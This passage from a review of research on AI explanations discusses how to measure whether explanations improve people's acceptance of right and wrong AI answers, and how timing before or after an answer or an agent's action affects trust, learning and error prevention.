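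Researchers can find g and h by measuring agreement with right answers and acceptance of wrong ones on the same cases, with and without the explanation. If there are more than two possible answers, they should measure error recovery instead of acceptance of wrong answers. They should also measure the effects separately for cases where the AI is sure and cases where it is unsure, since an explanation may persuade readers more in one group than the other.

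A faithfulness score can't replace these measurements. In the earlier example, a model diagnoses heart disease based on the false premise that low cholesterol clogs the arteries. An explanation that includes this premise is faithful. It will probably make a cardiologist distrust the diagnosis, but a patient may find it convincing. Its faithfulness score doesn't reflect this difference in whether readers accept the diagnosis. Normalized Simulatability Gain has a similar limit, because it doesn't account for whether the model's answer is right.

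A hospital could still test whether faithfulness affects its doctors' decisions by showing them explanations with high and low faithfulness scores for comparable cases and comparing g and h. If the low-scoring explanations led doctors to accept more wrong answers without a similar increase in the right answers they accepted, the hospital could use the score to decide which explanations to hide.

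## Explaining before the answer, after it, or before an agent acts

An explanation can also come before or after the AI's own answer, or before or after an action that the AI takes.

### Before or after the answer

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) tested explanations before and after an AI's output with 303 people. The AI was biased for some participants and unbiased for others. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while explanations afterwards seemed most valuable when it was unbiased. Seeing both tended to raise "perceived trust calibration" in either case, although the content could be repetitive.

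An explanation shown before the answer may help people spot bias because they know what to look for. Designers can rarely use this, though, because they should correct any bias they know about, and they can't tell which position is better if they don't know whether the AI is biased. Showing explanations both before and after the answer avoids the choice but gives people more to read.

Perceived calibration is how well people think their trust matches the AI's performance, whereas calibrated behaviour is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. For example, a doctor who accepts 55% of an AI's wrong diagnoses may read two explanations, feel sure that her trust matches the AI's performance, and still accept wrong diagnoses at the same rate. She can't notice the mismatch because she doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong.

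Reported trust can also change without a measurable change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links claims in an LLM's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered reported trust in the LLM (p = .015) but did not measurably change how much participants relied on it in their writing (p = .313), possibly because learning the interface left them less time to edit the text. Trust ratings alone would have suggested that participants had become more careful.

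### The order on the screen

An interface can show an answer and its explanation in a different order from the one in which the model wrote them. A chatbot can write a long reasoning trace, then show the answer at the top with the trace collapsed below it. Software can also show a post-hoc explanation before the answer, and a reader would probably assume that those reasons led to the answer. The display order may change what a reader anchors on, but it can't make an explanation more faithful.

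Most experiments with LLM text have varied whether people see the AI's reasoning, or how much of it, rather than whether it appears above or below the answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In a second phase, people had a good reason to disagree with the AI, because they had a relevant piece of information ("Personality Fit") that they knew it lacked. They agreed with the AI less often in this phase, but seeing its reasoning still raised agreement, from 77.3% to 81.3% (brief) or 81.7% (extensive). The length of the reasoning made no significant difference.

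### When the reader wants to learn

Students who read an explanation usually want to solve the next problem without help. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's explanations help them do so, and whether the explanations work better before or after students try a problem themselves.

About 1,200 people recruited online practised on two problems like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. Half saw the correct answer before they attempted each problem and half saw it afterwards. Some got only the answer. Others also got a standard GPT-4 explanation, or one from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to teach simple strategies, such as making up a convenient value for an unknown number. After a one-minute break, everyone solved two similar problems without help. A review, *LLMs4All* (2025), gives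 the test scores as approximate ranges:

| Help during practice | Help before the attempt | Help after the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50–52% | 52–55% |
| Answer and standard explanation | 50–55% | 65–70% |
| Answer and customised explanation | 55–60% | 65–70% |

Like most studies of timing, the experiment changed the timing of the answer and the explanation together, but the groups that saw only the answer help to separate their effects. Changing the timing of the answer alone made a difference of a few points at most, compared with at least 10 points when the answer came with a standard explanation. Most of the benefit of trying first therefore seems to come from reading the explanation after the attempt. The experiment had no group that saw the answer, tried the problem and then read the explanation, which would have tested this directly.

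People seem to have learned methods from the explanations. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, 51% of those who saw a standard explanation used its strategy on the test. In a second experiment, some of GPT-4's explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations but more than from the correct answer alone, perhaps because a sound method can still help on the next problem even if the arithmetic is wrong. An arithmetic error in a diagnosis or a drug dose, however, could harm the patient.

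Participants took a multiple-choice test a minute after practice, so the results show little about what people would remember a week later. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* notes that the experiment also had no group with ordinary textbook explanations. The advantage of trying first may therefore apply to explanations from any source.

*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) gives some support from a later classroom experiment. Statistics students worked on a problem that their last lesson had only partly prepared them for. Thirty had to try it before they could use ChatGPT, and 31 could use ChatGPT immediately. Those who tried first retained more. The students talked with ChatGPT freely, so the experiment tested the timing of access to a chatbot rather than the timing of a fixed explanation. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 73 students recruited, some for not following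 instructions, which could have made the groups less comparable.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that the clearest benefit of an AI tutor came after students made mistakes. Students using it were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover, although they spent longer on each question. Gains on a later test were only marginally significant, and were mostly on material the students had practised.

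### Why learning and deciding call for different timing

Akgun and Toker describe several reasons why even a failed attempt to answer helps a student. Trying to answer brings related knowledge to mind, which makes the right answer easier to connect to what the student already knows. A wrong guess can become a link between the question and the answer. An unanswered question may also make the student pay closer attention until she finds the answer. Similarly, *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that human tutors' explanations work best after a student gets stuck.

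These benefits appear later, but the attempt takes time now and may produce a wrong answer. In a practice problem, it takes a few minutes and a mistake harms nobody. A doctor seeing a patient may not have the time, and the priority is to get this diagnosis right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who consulted GPT-4 from the start did at least as well on the trial's cases as those who answered first. The trial didn't test which group would later diagnose better without GPT-4.

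Help that improves people's current work can leave them no better, or worse, at working alone. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which programming students with AI help got higher marks on an exercise but did not gain significantly more knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an assistant that had every solution and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it were less persistent and did worse on the next three problems than those who had worked alone.

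Withholding help for too long is also a mistake. Confusion can help a student learn if she resolves it, but not if it turns into frustration or boredom. Teachers call this balance the assistance dilemma. A hospital could reasonably ask trainees to diagnose past cases before they read an AI's explanation, but let them see one immediately in an emergency.

### Before or after an action

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching websites, running code or buying something. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website, sees that it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the entrance she learns that she owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed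 that all the children lived in the state.

The user had reviewed the agent's steps, and each was consistent with her request. She hadn't thought of residency, so nothing in the record made her question the agent's assumption about it. An explanation that stated the assumption before the purchase could have prevented the mistake, but after the purchase it could only help her find out what went wrong and ask for a correction.

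Explanations given before and after an action therefore need different content. Before an action, the user needs a short account of the choices she might want to change. Afterwards, someone who contests the result, such as a patient who received the wrong drug, needs an accurate record of what the agent did and why. An explanation given beforehand is also partly a plan, which the agent may not follow, but a program can compare the plan with the agent's recorded actions, so it is easier to check than most explanations. Users' preference for plans is a weaker reason to show them, because the format people liked most in Lim and colleagues' experiment, a plan followed by its steps, was poor for finding errors.

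In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues report that explanations given before an autonomous system acts improved trust and understanding in earlier research. They add that the best timing is still unclear, especially when people's workload varies.

An agent could stop and ask about every assumption, but a complex task may involve dozens, and many people don't want to watch an agent work. Two studies from 2026 tested ways to tell users about these assumptions without stopping the agent.

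### Showing choices while the agent works

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the agent's reasoning and code as they appear, and lists decisions that the user's instructions left open. For example, if someone asks for a website to organise a shared dinner, the panel may show that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. The user can open the entry to see the code. The panel also suggests further ideas and has its own chat, which can't change the agent's work.

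Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a large technology company. Eight made short videos and eight built small web tools. Each person completed one task with the panel and one without. The survey results are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
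| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw from the panel what kind of game the agent was building, wanted something else and intervened. Without the panel, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface.

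The extra effort came partly from thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and partly from working out how the panel's suggestions related to the agent's work. Suggestions about work several steps ahead were the most tiring. The panel also showed some decisions that people had meant to leave to the agent. A designer with no coding background didn't want to hear about an algorithm, but would have liked to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts. Many participants watched the panel instead of the code, so they might not have noticed a decision that the second model missed.

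Pu and colleagues compared the panel with no panel, so some of these effects may come from the ideas and the chat rather than the decision list. They did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better, or how often people accepted a bad decision. Five participants said that novelty had made them pay more attention.

### Showing choices after the agent has finished

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues waited until the agent had finished, then showed people what it could have done differently. The task was data analysis, where reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. They used two questions, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, they took nine defensible analyses that experts had specified, with results ranging from positive to negative.

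Each of the 48 participants stated a belief about the answer, read AI-generated results and stated the belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw three or all nine, in a table of the choices behind each result. The researchers measured deference as

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

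Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has a weight of 0.6. If several analyses are shown, the formula uses the most extreme result in the direction the person moved.

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28, so the person in this example would move to about 3 instead of 6. Final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. People spent 138 seconds longer reviewing. On nine-point scales, they rated the material as more complex (by 0.67 points) and its presentation as harder to follow (by 0.41). Productive mental effort may have risen slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. Showing nine analyses instead of three had smaller effects, all of which could be due to chance.

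People seldom thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the variables or the statistical model. Showing users alternatives can thus reveal options they would not have known to ask about.

The size of the effect is partly due to the study's design. When participants saw only one result, it was always an extreme one, and an agent that happened to choose a typical analysis would mislead people less. Experts had also chosen the alternatives, whereas an agent would have to find them itself and might overlook the same assumption each time. Three ticket prices would not have helped the teacher if they all assumed the children lived in the state. People can also misuse a choice of results, and one participant settled on the analysis closest to their own belief.

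Neither study compared different times for showing people an agent's choices, and their tasks and measures differed too much to tell whether people should see those choices during the agent's work or afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to show the same choices before, during or after the same task, and measure how many unwanted actions people prevented and how long they spent.

When an action is hard to undo, the agent can finish the harmless part of the task and explain its assumptions before it does the rest. The aquarium agent could have looked up prices without interrupting anyone, then shown the teacher the resident and non-resident prices before it bought the tickets. An extra 138 seconds of review would be worthwhile for a school trip, but the same review for each of a hundred small purchases would take almost four hours.
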